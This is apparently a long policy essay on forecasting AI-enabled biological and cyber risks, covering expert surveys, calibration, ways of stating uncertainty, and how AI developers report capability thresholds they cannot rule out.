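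The institute's summary of the study gives the median expert's answer as 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% if AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers problems that come up in laboratory work. Safeguards made almost as much difference as capability. If AI let half of all non-experts make an influenza virus, the median was 1.25%, but it fell to 0.4% if developers also protected their models against misuse and companies that sell synthetic genetic material had to screen their customers.

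The experts attached no condition to the 0.3% and could allow for whatever AI they expected, so it is not a Baseline in SaferAI's sense. We can therefore use it to infer roughly how likely they thought it was that AI would match the virologists. Someone who estimates 0.3% overall and 1.5% if AI matches the virologists can give that condition at most a 20% chance, because 20% of 1.5% is already 0.3%.

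Most participants expected AI to reach this level only after 2030. The researchers then tested OpenAI's o3 and found that it already matched the best team in April 2025. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the Centre for the Governance of AI's page on the study, says that language models had "already crossed this performance threshold". They had probably also crossed a second threshold, on long written questions about biological risk.

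This shows that the forecast of timing was wrong but does not test the forecast of risk. The outcome in 2028 will hardly test it either. A year without such an epidemic has a probability of 99.7% if the annual risk is 0.3%, and 98.5% if it is 1.5%. It would take about 250 years without an epidemic to favour the lower estimate by 20 to 1. A single epidemic would favour the higher estimate by only 5 to 1, and investigators would still have to find out whether AI had played a part.

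The bars on the study's main chart can mislead readers about how much the experts agreed. They are 95% confidence intervals for the median, so they show how precisely the survey measured it. With 46 experts, such an interval runs roughly from the 16th-lowest estimate to the 31st, which leaves out nearly two-thirds of the estimates.

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, a later survey, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists how likely a similar epidemic was in 2028, using a slightly broader definition that included $1 trillion of damage. The median was again 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%. That 200-fold range is far larger than the fivefold change in risk that the median expert in the earlier study expected from the virology capability.

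The second median is also oddly low. The first panel had put the risk at 1.5% if AI matched the virologists, and AI had already done so by the time of the later survey. The two panels included different people, and some in the second may not have known about o3's result. Others may have thought the test meant less once an AI had passed it. If so, conditional forecasts can overstate how much people will change their minds when the condition comes true.

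### Forecasting a trial that was already under way

The main task for those 77 people was to predict the results of Hong and colleagues' trial of laboratory novices. The median forecaster expected 12% of the group without AI and 27% of the group with AI to complete all three core tasks.

| Group | Forecast without AI | Forecast with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
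| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Virologists knew the most about the work and did worst at forecasting, perhaps because they found it hard to imagine how difficult the work is for beginners. But there were only 17 virologists, and Parry and colleagues describe the differences between groups as noisy.

The forecast of 27% was clearly wrong, since it implied about 21 successes among the 77 people in the AI group and there were four. The forecast of AI's effect is harder to reject, because dividing 27% by 12% gives a 2.25-fold improvement, which is below the 2.62 upper limit of the trial's confidence interval for that ratio. So the trial showed that forecasters had greatly overestimated how many novices would succeed, but it was too small to show that they had misjudged AI's benefit by as much as the medians suggest.

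Three months later, 65 of the forecasters learned the trial's results and answered again. For the epidemic, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Their answers were also much closer together, but they had seen one another's forecasts, so part of the agreement may have come from imitation.

Their predictions for a repeat of the trial in 2026, with newer models and the same number of people, were close together. The median was 7%, and the middle half ran from 6% to 7.5%. The only possible result within that range is five successes out of 77. Even if the true rate were exactly 7%, chance alone would put the result outside the range 82% of the time. The range shows how closely the forecasters agreed, and a reader who treated it as a range of likely outcomes would be badly overconfident.

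### Why early checks mostly catch slow forecasts

Predicting further ahead adds uncertainty, as it does when someone extends a trend, and several forecasts for 2030 have already failed. But unfamiliar quantities can be hard to predict even at short range. The trial with novices was almost over when people tried to predict its result, and they still missed. They had no earlier trial of this kind to guide them, whereas for most benchmarks they had years of scores.

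The long-range forecasts already known to be wrong are also a biased sample. If someone predicted that AI would reach a certain level in 2030, we can tell that the prediction was too slow as soon as AI reaches that level early, but we can't tell that it was too fast until 2030 has passed. The early record will therefore make long-range forecasts look too slow, even if equal numbers turn out wrong in each direction.

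The same problem affects a large test of forecasts by AI. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, asked six language models about 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026. When asked whether a described advance would happen, no model was right more than 53% of the time, although always answering no would have scored 57%. The models were also substantially overconfident. When asked to date an advance, they were on average 5 to 36 months too late. But that part of the test included only advances that had already happened, so it left out any that a model expected too early and that still haven't happened. Part of the lateness therefore comes from how the test selected advances.

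The overconfidence is more troubling for SaferAI's work because a language model supplied the estimates for eight of its nine scenarios. Language models have become better at forecasting general questions. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the difficulty-adjusted Brier score, where lower is better, fell from 0.131 for GPT-4 to 0.101 for GPT-4.5. But this improvement doesn't guarantee good ranges for crimes involving tools that nobody has used yet.

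Some forecasts cannot be scored as clearly right or wrong even when their date arrives. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviews predictions for that year partway through it. One was easy to score, because several AI systems got full marks at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July, including on the hardest problem. Another was that AI could write a publishable mathematics paper from scratch. AI agents had by then settled more than a dozen open questions with verified proofs, but several people doubted that the agents could explain the work well enough to write the paper unaided, so the review calls that prediction ambiguous.

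### Has the saturated level arrived?

SaferAI's saturated level requires a perfect score on both Cybench and BountyBench. This is stricter than Epoch AI's definition, which counts any score close to the highest achievable as saturated. Claude Mythos Preview has essentially saturated Cybench, where the difference between the two definitions is small.

The condition also requires AI to reach the saturated level on BountyBench. SaferAI's figure of 12.5% dates from October 2025, so it is too old to describe the systems of late 2026. Success on Cybench cannot replace a new BountyBench score, because the best results on the two benchmarks were more than 40 points apart in 2025. The evidence therefore establishes that AI has reached the saturated level on Cybench, but not whether it has done so on BountyBench.

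Each of SaferAI's risk factors depends on only one of the two benchmarks. So if AI has saturated only Cybench, the right estimate lies somewhere between the published SOTA and saturated estimates, and SaferAI would have to recalculate it.

### Comparing the forecast with real losses

Even with both benchmarks saturated, a total for ransomware or cybercrime losses in 2026 could not yet test the forecast, partly because the forecast ranges are so wide. For ransomware against small firms, the simulated panel's 90% range was about $9 million to $1.7 billion a year at the SOTA level, and $30 million to $2.9 billion at the saturated level. Any figure between $30 million and $1.7 billion fits both ranges, including SaferAI's Baseline estimate of $102 million. If the true figure were $500 million, the interval scores would be 2.3 for the SOTA range and 2.0 for the saturated one, and the difference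 would reflect only the widths of the ranges.

SaferAI also assumed that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI. *A Mythos moment* (Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, 2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, notes that Anthropic released Mythos only to selected partners. Price would not have kept many criminals away. The bulletin estimates that a full attack would cost $5,000 to $10,000 in computing with Mythos Preview, about a fifth of that with other leading models, and as little as $50 with the cheapest models. Low losses in 2026 could therefore mean either that the AI is less dangerous than the experts thought or that few criminals could use it.

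Defences have changed too, although SaferAI held them constant. The makers of the Firefox browser fixed six times as many security faults each month after Mythos Preview was announced. From 2022 to 2025, organisations published 10 critical software flaws a day, and after 1 April 2026 they published almost 20. Aldasoro and colleagues caution that these counts also reflect a growing software industry and more security researchers, and they do not know whether the faster repairs will last. If faster repairs prevent attacks, losses will stay below a forecast that assumed constant defences, even though that forecast could have been right if defences had not changed.

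Records of attacks are incomplete and late. Aldasoro and colleagues report that known data breaches rose sharply in 2025 and that more of them were automated, but the data cover the type of incident better than the tools used, since attackers do not report themselves. Newly found software flaws also take time to enter public databases, so counts for recent months keep rising. A breach late in the year may not be counted until the next year.

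The scenario is also much narrower than the usual totals, because it covers only ransomware attacks on small firms. Suppose losses from all ransomware were $2 billion, and small firms' share of that tripled from $100 million to $300 million. The total would rise by only 10%, which would be hard to distinguish from the usual yearly swings in ransom payments.

A fair test would need:

- current scores on both benchmarks for the AI that criminals can actually use, and the date when they gained access
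- counts of attempted and successful attacks on firms of the right size, including the ones that victims did not make public
- the damage per attack, with the same costs included as in the forecast
- evidence of which attacks used AI, and for which steps
- an estimate of losses without AI, from similar attackers who lacked access to it, and a record of how defences changed

Measuring each risk factor separately would be more useful than measuring the total more accurately, because a predicted total can be right by accident. If there were twice as many attacks as the experts predicted but each did half the expected damage, the total loss would match their forecast even though they were wrong about both factors.

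## How can growing uncertainty be stated honestly?

Nobody has yet collected the data for such a test, so anyone who uses a forecast for the saturated level has to rely on the forecaster's own account of how uncertain it is. The forecaster may be falsely precise and make an estimate for a future AI look as well founded as one for the present. "Losses will be $2 million a year without AI and $31 million with an AI that solves every benchmark task" doesn't show that the first figure is based on incident records and the second on guesses. The forecaster may also be so vague that no outcome could show the forecast was wrong. "Advanced AI could greatly increase losses" would still be true if losses rose a hundredfold, doubled or stayed the same.

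Avoiding one failure can easily lead to the other. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, has faced this problem for decades. Its *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) asks authors to make their findings general enough to fit the evidence, but not so general that they mean nothing.

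### Ranges and thresholds

The simplest format gives a few percentiles of the loss at each level of capability. In the earlier invented example, AI raised the median loss from $2 million to $10 million a year and widened the 90% interval from a 21-fold range to a 236-fold range. Such statements are specific enough that a result outside the interval counts against the forecaster, and they show how much the uncertainty grew.

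Percentiles don't show why a range is wide. A 236-fold range based on years of erratic records looks the same as one based on nine people's guesses about an AI that does not exist. Printing the two side by side in the same format is a mild form of false precision unless the forecaster labels each with the kind of evidence behind it.

Percentiles also leave out the worst outcomes. A 95th percentile of $154 million could go with a worst case of $200 million or $200 billion. A forecaster can address this by giving the chance that the loss exceeds a stated amount. In the example, the chance that the average yearly loss exceeds $100 million is about 1 in 90,000 without AI and 1 in 12 with it. If AI had raised the median to $10 million but left the uncertainty unchanged, that chance would be only 1 in 160. Most of the increase therefore comes from the forecaster's greater uncertainty.

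This format requires forecasters to give an opinion about the far end of the curve, where there is little or no data. It also treats a loss of $101 million and one of $10 billion as the same event. The choice of threshold can make AI look more or less dangerous: AI raises the chance of a loss above $5 million about fourfold, from 16% to 66%, but raises the chance of a loss above $100 million more than 7,000-fold. Forecasters can avoid this problem by choosing several thresholds in advance, which together trace the curve that Kaplan and Garrick wanted.

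These figures describe uncertainty about the average yearly loss, so a forecast for one particular year would need a wider curve.

### Likelihood and confidence

Climate scientists and intelligence analysts state the likelihood of an outcome separately from their confidence, which is a judgement about the evidence for a finding. IPCC authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement as low, medium or high, then combine the two ratings into one of five confidence levels, from very low to very high.

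US intelligence analysts follow ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the office that oversees the country's intelligence agencies. Both systems attach fixed percentages to words, but not the same percentages:

| Term | IPCC | US intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | 66–100% | 55–80% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–20% |
| Lowest term on the scale | 0–1% ("exceptionally unlikely") | 1–5% ("almost no chance") |

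US intelligence analysts call a 60% chance "likely", while climate scientists call it "about as likely as not". Their scales are also too coarse for rare catastrophes. The intelligence scale has no term for the 0.3% chance of an epidemic in the biological risk survey, and it uses the same term for the survey's conditional estimate of 1.5% as for 5%. Forecasters of rare events should therefore give the number. Mastrandrea and colleagues also prefer numbers where there is enough information.

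More useful for AI is the way Mastrandrea and colleagues match the form of a statement to how much its authors know:

| What the authors know | What they should report |
|---|---|
| Not even whether a quantity will rise or fall | The evidence, the level of agreement, and what would push it each way |
| The direction of change, but not its size | Their confidence in the direction, where possible |
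| The order of magnitude | Their confidence in it, and in any assumption that strongly affects it |
| A range | The probability that the truth lies inside it, where possible |
| The probability of an event | That probability, if confidence is high or very high |
| A whole probability distribution | The curve or several percentiles, if confidence is high or very high |

Under these rules, a forecast would become less exact as capability rises. A forecaster might give a range for ransomware losses at Baseline, an order of magnitude at the SOTA level, and only a direction at the saturated level. This avoids false precision, but a direction alone is close to vague. A company deciding how much to spend on security can do little with "losses would be higher (medium confidence)". ODNI, by contrast, tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgements just to reduce the risk of being wrong.

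Mastrandrea and colleagues also recommend judging a cause and its effect separately when one finding depends on another. This suits conditional forecasts, because a forecaster may have low confidence that criminals will have a particular AI system next year but high confidence that losses would rise if they had it.

Confidence labels can be vague too. A review by the National Intelligence University (2024), based on information up to April 2019, found that US agencies disagreed about what the labels meant and that most analyses seemed to default to "moderate". Readers were confused when one sentence contained both a likelihood and a confidence level. ODNI banned the combination in 2015, but the confusion continued.

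Likelihood and confidence are not fully independent, which is part of the difficulty. In the review's example, an analyst says that one country will almost certainly invade another tomorrow, then adds that confidence in this judgement is low. The two statements make no sense together, because near-certainty requires good evidence. Near-impossibility requires it too, so a forecaster with poor evidence cannot justify giving a chance of 1 in 90,000.

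Instead of just saying "low confidence", forecasters can be more informative by stating how far new evidence could move their estimate, as in "The chance is 10%, but a good trial could lower it to 2% or raise it to 40%." Later evidence can then show whether they were right about how far the estimate could move.

### One probability or several?

Forecasters who cannot defend a single number can give a range by using a probability box. It consists of two curves, which show the lowest and highest defensible chance of exceeding each amount of loss. Suppose a forecaster thinks the median loss could be anywhere from $3 million to $30 million, with a σ of 0.7 around it. The chance of a loss above $100 million is then between 1.5% and 23%.

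The box doesn't show which values inside it are more plausible. Its edges can also be falsely precise, since the forecaster may have no better reason to set an edge at 1.5% than at 0.5%. And because doubts about the risk factors compound, the box can become too wide to be useful. At the extreme, a range of 0% to 100% is always correct but gives the reader no information.

People have long disagreed about whether forecasters should go further and settle on one probability. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) trace the dispute to the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 described situations where people can list the possible events but can't assign probabilities to them. They think advanced AI is a harder case because nobody can even list the events. They argue that probabilities lose much of their meaning when some outcomes are unknown, because probabilities are supposed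 to cover all the possible outcomes.

Supporters of a single probability reply that nobody can make a decision without one. Suppose a defence costs $50 million and would prevent a loss of $1 billion, and experts put the chance of that loss anywhere between 1% and 20%. If only the average cost matters, the defence is worth buying when the chance is above 5%. Whether a government buys it or refuses, its choice implies a judgement about whether the chance is above 5%. If the government doesn't state a probability, nobody can check that judgement later.

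The best argument against giving a single probability is that it doesn't show how firmly someone holds it. For example, someone might know that one coin is fair and think every possible bias of a second coin is equally likely. They should give both coins a 50% chance of heads. If each coin then lands heads ten times in a row, they should still give the first a 50% chance of heads, but the second 92%.

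Defenders can answer that a probability distribution over the possible biases captures this difference, and that its average still gives one number. But the 92% figure depends on the starting assumption that every bias is equally likely, and no evidence supports that assumption either. With a coin, the starting assumption matters less as tosses accumulate. At the saturated level there are no observations, so the assumption largely determines the result.

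Sets of probabilities have their own problem, because they can't guide a decision without an extra rule. One rule is to act as if the highest probability in the set were correct. The government would then buy the defence, because 20% is above 5%. But a government that applied this rule to many risks would spend the most on the ones people understand least, because their ranges extend furthest upwards. Another rule is to reject an option only if it is worse than an alternative at every probability in the set, which in this case rejects nothing.

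A set of probabilities therefore better describes what forecasters know, but a single probability is more useful for deciding what to do. Forecasters can publish both, labelling the central estimate as a judgement. If they know what decision their readers face, they can add the break-even probability, at which the better choice changes. It may be much easier to find out whether the chance is above a break-even point of 5%, for example, than to estimate the chance itself.

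### When the whole calculation may be wrong

Percentiles, thresholds and probability boxes usually describe uncertainty within a calculation, and Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that experts tend to underestimate the chance that its structure is wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, offer a way to include that chance. They point out that a calculated probability applies only if the argument behind it is sound. If X is the event, its overall probability is:

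**P(X) = P(X given the model is sound) × P(sound) + P(X given it is not) × P(not sound)**

Suppose a risk model gives a 1% chance that losses will exceed $1 billion, and the forecaster thinks the chance is 5% if the model is wrong. If the forecaster is 80% confident in the model, the overall chance is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 5%, or 1.8%. At 50% confidence, it is 3%. A forecaster who trusts the model less as capability rises therefore has to report a higher risk, even if the model's estimate stays at 1%.

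The correction matters most when the calculated probability is tiny. In an example from Ord and colleagues, a safety report gives the chance of a catastrophe as one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall chance is just over one in a million. That is a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. No human argument is reliable enough to support a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰, yet *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano once spoke of such probabilities.

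The same reasoning undermines the figure of 1 in 90,000 for the invented attack without AI. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the calculation is badly wrong, and a 1% chance of such a loss if it is. The possibility of a mistake alone then adds 1 in 10,000 to the risk, about nine times the calculated figure.

To estimate how far to trust a model, Ord and colleagues separate three ways in which it can fail:

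**P(sound) = P(theory is adequate) × P(model is adequate, given the theory) × P(calculation is correct)**

For a cyber-risk forecast, the theory might be that attacks are chains of steps that AI can make easier. The model is a particular list of steps and risk factors, with defences held constant, and the calculation is the computer simulation. If a forecaster puts the chances that the theory, model and calculation are adequate at 90%, 70% and 98%, the chance that all three are adequate is 62%. "Adequate" means accurate enough for the purpose, so the forecaster has to define it first, for example as estimating the average loss to within a factor of ten.

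The model is often the weakest part of a forecast. Ord and colleagues give the example of Castle Bravo, a 1954 American nuclear test whose designers predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons. It produced 15 megatons because their model left out a reaction that contributed most of the energy. They made this error even though they understood the underlying physics and knew the stakes were high.

The hardest number to estimate is the chance of X if the model is wrong, because by then the forecaster has discarded the best available guide. It could come from several places:

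- **Another method.** Experts could estimate the total loss directly, without using the model's formula. This helps only if the two methods do not share the same mistake.
- **Past failures.** If losses turned out to be this large in 2 of 40 comparable cases where a model had failed, the figure would be 5%. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.6% to 17%, so at 50% trust the overall chance is between 0.8% and 9%.
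- **The decision itself.** A forecaster can calculate how high the figure would have to be to matter. If the greatest acceptable risk is 2%, the limit is 6% at 80% trust and 3% at 50% trust. The question is then whether anyone can justify a figure below the limit.

Ord and colleagues used the last approach on the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that some people feared might destroy the Earth. For illustration, they set a limit of 1,000 expected deaths and assumed a one in 10,000 chance that the safety argument was flawed. To stay within that limit, the chance of disaster if the argument was flawed would have to be below 0.15%. They thought nobody could claim a chance that low without a substantive argument.

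Allowing for the chance that a model is wrong can lower a risk estimate as well as raise it, so it isn't the same as adding a safety margin. Ord and colleagues agree, but they were concerned with tiny probabilities, where almost any alternative estimate is higher. The probabilities in forecasts for very capable AI are often not tiny. If a model gives a 40% chance of a large loss, and a forecaster thinks the model has a 50% chance of being right and that the chance of loss is 10% if it is wrong, the combined estimate is 25%.

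A second, independent model can reduce the doubt. If two models each have a 20% chance of being wrong for unrelated reasons, the chance that both are wrong is 4%. Two cyber-risk models that rely on the same benchmarks and assume that defences stay constant would reduce it much less, because the same mistake could affect both.

### Stories about events with no precedent

The formula makes room for events that the model leaves out, but it doesn't describe them. Scenarios can describe such events without assigning them a probability. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) trace ways in which AI could contribute to human extinction or the permanent collapse of civilisation, and explicitly decline to estimate a probability. They break each path into links, such as a first failure, its spread, failed attempts to stop it and a failure to recover. Each link needs its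 own evidence, and a safeguard that blocks an essential link blocks the path.

Describing scenarios without probabilities requires forecasters to explain causes and avoids false precision. But readers cannot tell which scenarios deserve the most attention, and may assume they are about equally likely. Also, no outcome can contradict a claim that something "could" happen. A partial remedy is to name the signs that would change one's view of each alternative, as the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) asks analysts to do. Forecasters can make a scenario testable by stating what people should observe by a certain date if it is under way.

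Carpenter and colleagues propose adding numbers to the stories, in a repeated process that they call dark speculation:

1. One team writes a detailed account of a catastrophe that has not happened.
2. A separate group of insurance underwriters estimates how likely it is and how much damage it would do.
3. The organisers combine these estimates with estimates for kinds of events that have already happened.
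4. They publish the story and the revised total, and the first team writes another story.

A US government programme for terrorism insurance already does part of this. It once gave insurers a detailed scenario of a radioactive car bomb attack in Atlanta and asked what they would have to pay. But it did not ask how likely the attack was, which is harder to estimate for an event without precedent.

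To see what the process adds, suppose it produces five separate scenarios, each with a 0.5% chance per year and a loss of $4 billion. Each adds $20 million to the expected yearly loss, for a total of $100 million. Carpenter and colleagues compare this with an analyst who relies on past events and only occasionally thinks of others:

**underestimate = (1 − share of imagined events noticed) × yearly frequency × average loss**

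An analyst who notices 30% of such events would underestimate the expected loss by $70 million. But this result takes the underwriters' estimates as the standard and assumes their errors average out to zero. It shows how much analysts underestimate losses by ignoring unprecedented events, if somebody can estimate those events well. It is not evidence that underwriters can, and Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates cannot be checked without a real catastrophe.

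The most valuable part of the proposal may be that it separates storytellers from underwriters. A storyteller who spends weeks on a catastrophe may come to find it plausible, while an underwriter can find it vivid and still assign it a probability near zero. Added detail makes this judgement harder, because it makes a story more convincing but less likely to come true exactly as written. Underwriters would therefore have to assign probabilities to whole classes of similar events, and keep the classes from overlapping so that they do not count any loss twice.

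Carpenter and colleagues list other limits: storytellers may stay close to familiar events, one catastrophe may trigger another, and attackers could learn from published scenarios. Some events will remain unimagined however many rounds the organisers run, so the total should be labelled as covering only the events people thought of.

### How readers respond

Forecasters may hesitate to state all this uncertainty for fear of losing readers' trust. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four experiments and a field experiment on the BBC News website that tested whether stating uncertainty reduces trust. Participants read short, news-like texts that expressed uncertainty in words or as a numerical range. Some covered contested topics such as climate change and immigration. Numerical uncertainty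 had only a minor effect on trust. People's existing beliefs affected how much they trusted the facts, but not how they responded to the uncertainty.

*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports much the same result from an experiment with 10,519 people, using COVID-19 statistics. Adding a range may have slightly reduced trust in the number, but it had no effect on trust in the source.

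These encouraging results do not transfer easily to AI risk. The COVID-19 statistics described the present, while AI risk forecasts describe a hypothetical future. Kerr and colleagues also did not control how wide the ranges were, and earlier work suggests that people may trust very wide ranges less. Forecasts for the saturated level can have ranges whose ends differ by a factor of hundreds or thousands, and readers might reasonably conclude that the forecaster knows very little. If they are right, some loss of trust in the number is appropriate.

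In older studies of environmental health risks, 25% to 49% of participants took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% took it as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence, according to the review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*. In small focus groups about breast cancer screening, a confidence interval confused women with less education and reduced their trust, while women with more education generally wanted patients to see it. A short explanation of what a range means may therefore matter as much as the range.

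Teigen (2022) explains in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* that probabilities expressed in words draw the reader's attention to one outcome. "It is possible" draws attention to the event happening, and "it is doubtful" to it not happening, although a forecaster could use either for a 30% chance. Mastrandrea and colleagues recommend stating the probability of both outcomes, such as a 10% chance that losses will exceed $1 billion and a 90% chance that they won't.

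### A forecast written out

The table below is an invented forecast of the average yearly loss from one type of attack on small firms. The ranges apply if the model is sound, and the row after them allows for the chance that it isn't.

| | Baseline | SOTA level (1 January 2027) | Saturated level |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Date** | Made on 1 January 2027, for 2027 | Made on 1 January 2027, for 2027 | Made on 1 January 2027, for 2027 |
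| **Condition** | Attackers get no meaningful help from AI | Attackers have unrestricted use of the best AI available on 1 January 2027 | Attackers have unrestricted use, all year, of an AI that solves every task in two named benchmarks |
| **Median** | $2 million | $10 million | $40 million |
| **90% range** | $0.4 million to $9 million | $0.7 million to $150 million | $1 million to $1.6 billion |
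| **Chance of more than $100 million** | 0.1% | 10% | 37% |
| **Type of evidence** | Police and insurance records from before criminals used AI widely | Tests in mock networks, a few known incidents and nine experts' estimates | Nine experts' estimates, with no observations of criminals using such an AI |
| **Main assumption** | Unreported attacks cost about as much as reported ones | Success in tests carries over to weakly defended firms | Skill at benchmark tasks carries over to every step of an attack |
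| **Outside the model** | Changes in crime since the records end | Better defences, and newcomers attracted by higher profits | Better defences, newcomers, and kinds of attack with no past cases |
| **What would change it** | A survey that finds many more unreported attacks | A trial comparing teams with and without AI, or a reliable count of AI-assisted attacks | Tests of the first such AI against human defenders, or evidence of how criminals use it |

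For a loss above $100 million, the forecaster gives the model a 95% chance of being right at Baseline, 80% at the SOTA level and 50% at the saturated level. If the model is wrong, the forecaster puts the chance of such a loss at 2%, 15% and 40% respectively, based on the experts' direct estimates. Allowing for model failure raises the Baseline figure about a hundredfold, from 0.001% to 0.1%, but the saturated figure only from 34% to 37%. The saturated figure changes little, even though doubt about the model is greatest at that level, because it was already close to the experts' direct estimate.

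The forecaster adds a separate statement about timing: "There is a 15% chance that criminals will have an AI at the saturated level throughout 2027. Confidence in this judgement is low because developers may restrict access." If criminals don't get such an AI, the losses recorded in 2027 can't be used to test the saturated estimate.

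## How do developers and regulators report what they cannot rule out?

AI developers rarely publish risk forecasts as probabilities. When they release a model, they usually report whether it has crossed a capability threshold. Since May 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have several times reported that they could not rule this out, and have applied stronger safeguards as a precaution. But "could not rule this out" could mean a 2% chance or a 60% chance, and the right response depends on which.

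### Ruling in and ruling out

To rule a capability in, a developer has to show that a model has it. To rule it out, the developer has to show that the model lacks it. Often the evidence does neither. Suppose a developer considers a model dangerous if it can complete a simulated attack more than 20% of the time:

| Successful attempts | 95% confidence interval for the success rate | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
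| 20 of 40 | 34% to 66% | Ruled in |
| 0 of 40 | 0% to 9% | Ruled out |
| 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% | Neither |
| 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% | Neither |

Ten failures in a row do not rule out a dangerous success rate. At 95% confidence, ruling out a rate above 5% would take 59 failures in a row, and ruling out a rate above 1% would take 299.

When the evidence shows neither that a model has reached a threshold nor that it is well below it, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. Anthropic's policy requires stronger protections if a model reaches a threshold, but also "if we have not yet determined" that it is "sufficiently far below".

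Dangerous capabilities become harder to rule out as models saturate the tests for them. Developers cannot test real attacks, so they use easier substitute tasks. A model that fails an easier task probably can't do the real one, so developers had good grounds for ruling out dangerous capabilities in early models. They can't use that argument once a model passes, but passing doesn't show that the model could help a real attacker.

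Failures can also be weaker evidence of inability than they seem. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes test results as a "lower bound" on capability, because better prompting, extra training or longer runs might reveal more. OpenAI calculates confidence intervals by resampling a model's own attempts, and warns that they can be too narrow when success rates are close to 0% or 100%. If a model fails a task five times out of five, every resample also contains five failures, so the interval has zero width, even though the result is compatible with a success rate of up to 45%.

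### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains why the company released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under its third level of protection before deciding whether the model needed it. The threshold for that level covers models that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Opus 4 had done clearly better than its predecessor on substitute tasks, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tested.

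The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes one piece of evidence, a small trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and another also had Claude without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. According to *Claude 4*, an online primer, the average score was 25% ± 13% without AI and 63% ± 13% with Opus 4, a 2.53-fold improvement. Anthropic judged this too close to its limit of 2.8-fold to rule out that the model had reached the threshold.

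The gap between 2.53 and 2.8 is far smaller than the error. The true ratio could be anywhere from about 1.4 to 4.4 if the ± figures are 95% intervals, or from 0.8 to 7.5 if they are standard errors. In either case, someone with no other evidence would put the chance that the true ratio exceeded 2.8 at roughly 40%. Anthropic's explanation of its decision includes no such probability.

The same trial gave a ratio of 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released at the same time and judged not to be near the threshold. Even if that ratio had the narrower of the two relative errors, its interval would reach 3.0, so the trial alone could not have ruled out the threshold for Sonnet 4 either. Anthropic also relied on other tests and on experts who probed both models.

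For Opus 4, Anthropic added filters that check requests and answers for help with biological weapons, and offered rewards to people who report ways around them. To prevent theft of the model, it used more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data can leave its systems. It kept testing the model and said it might remove or adjust the protections if Opus 4 turned out to be below the threshold. Anthropic did rule out the need for its fourth level of protection.

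### From biology to cyberattacks

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025, when it treated ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and use other software, as "High" in biology and chemistry. The High level is for models that could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm, and OpenAI acknowledged that it did not have "definitive evidence" that ChatGPT agent could do this. It used the same wording for GPT-5. The safeguards for ChatGPT agent included refusing dangerous requests and, according to Fortune (2025), flagging suspicious ones for expert review.

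*Risky Business*, a publication by NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praises the rating as a model of precaution. *ChatGPT Agent*, a critic's online post, objects that outsiders could not check OpenAI's claim to have the security controls that go with a High rating. A precautionary rating reduces risk only if the safeguards exist and work, and showing that they do requires separate evidence.

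In February 2026, OpenAI also treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High for cyberattacks as a precaution. Figures collected in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) suggest that it was unclear whether the model had reached that level. On The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a company, the model completed about 11 of the 32 steps on average and never finished in ten attempts.

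OpenAI's next level, Critical, includes models that can carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from start to finish, given only a general goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" this level for GPT-6 Astra, and on 1 September it designated Astra Critical. Readers could not tell from "cannot rule out" how likely that designation was.

In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a different threshold, for automating AI research, but said that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it wanted. It committed to publishing a report on the risk of sabotage by each new model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. The same month, it adopted a policy that, according to the summary *RSP Evaluations*, puts less weight on whether a model has crossed a threshold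 and more on its overall risk.

| Date | Model | Capability | Developer's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Significant help with weapons of mass destruction | Not ruled out |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | High, biology and chemistry | Treated as High without definitive evidence |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | High, cyber | Treated as High as a precaution |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Automating AI research | Threshold not crossed, but harder to rule out |
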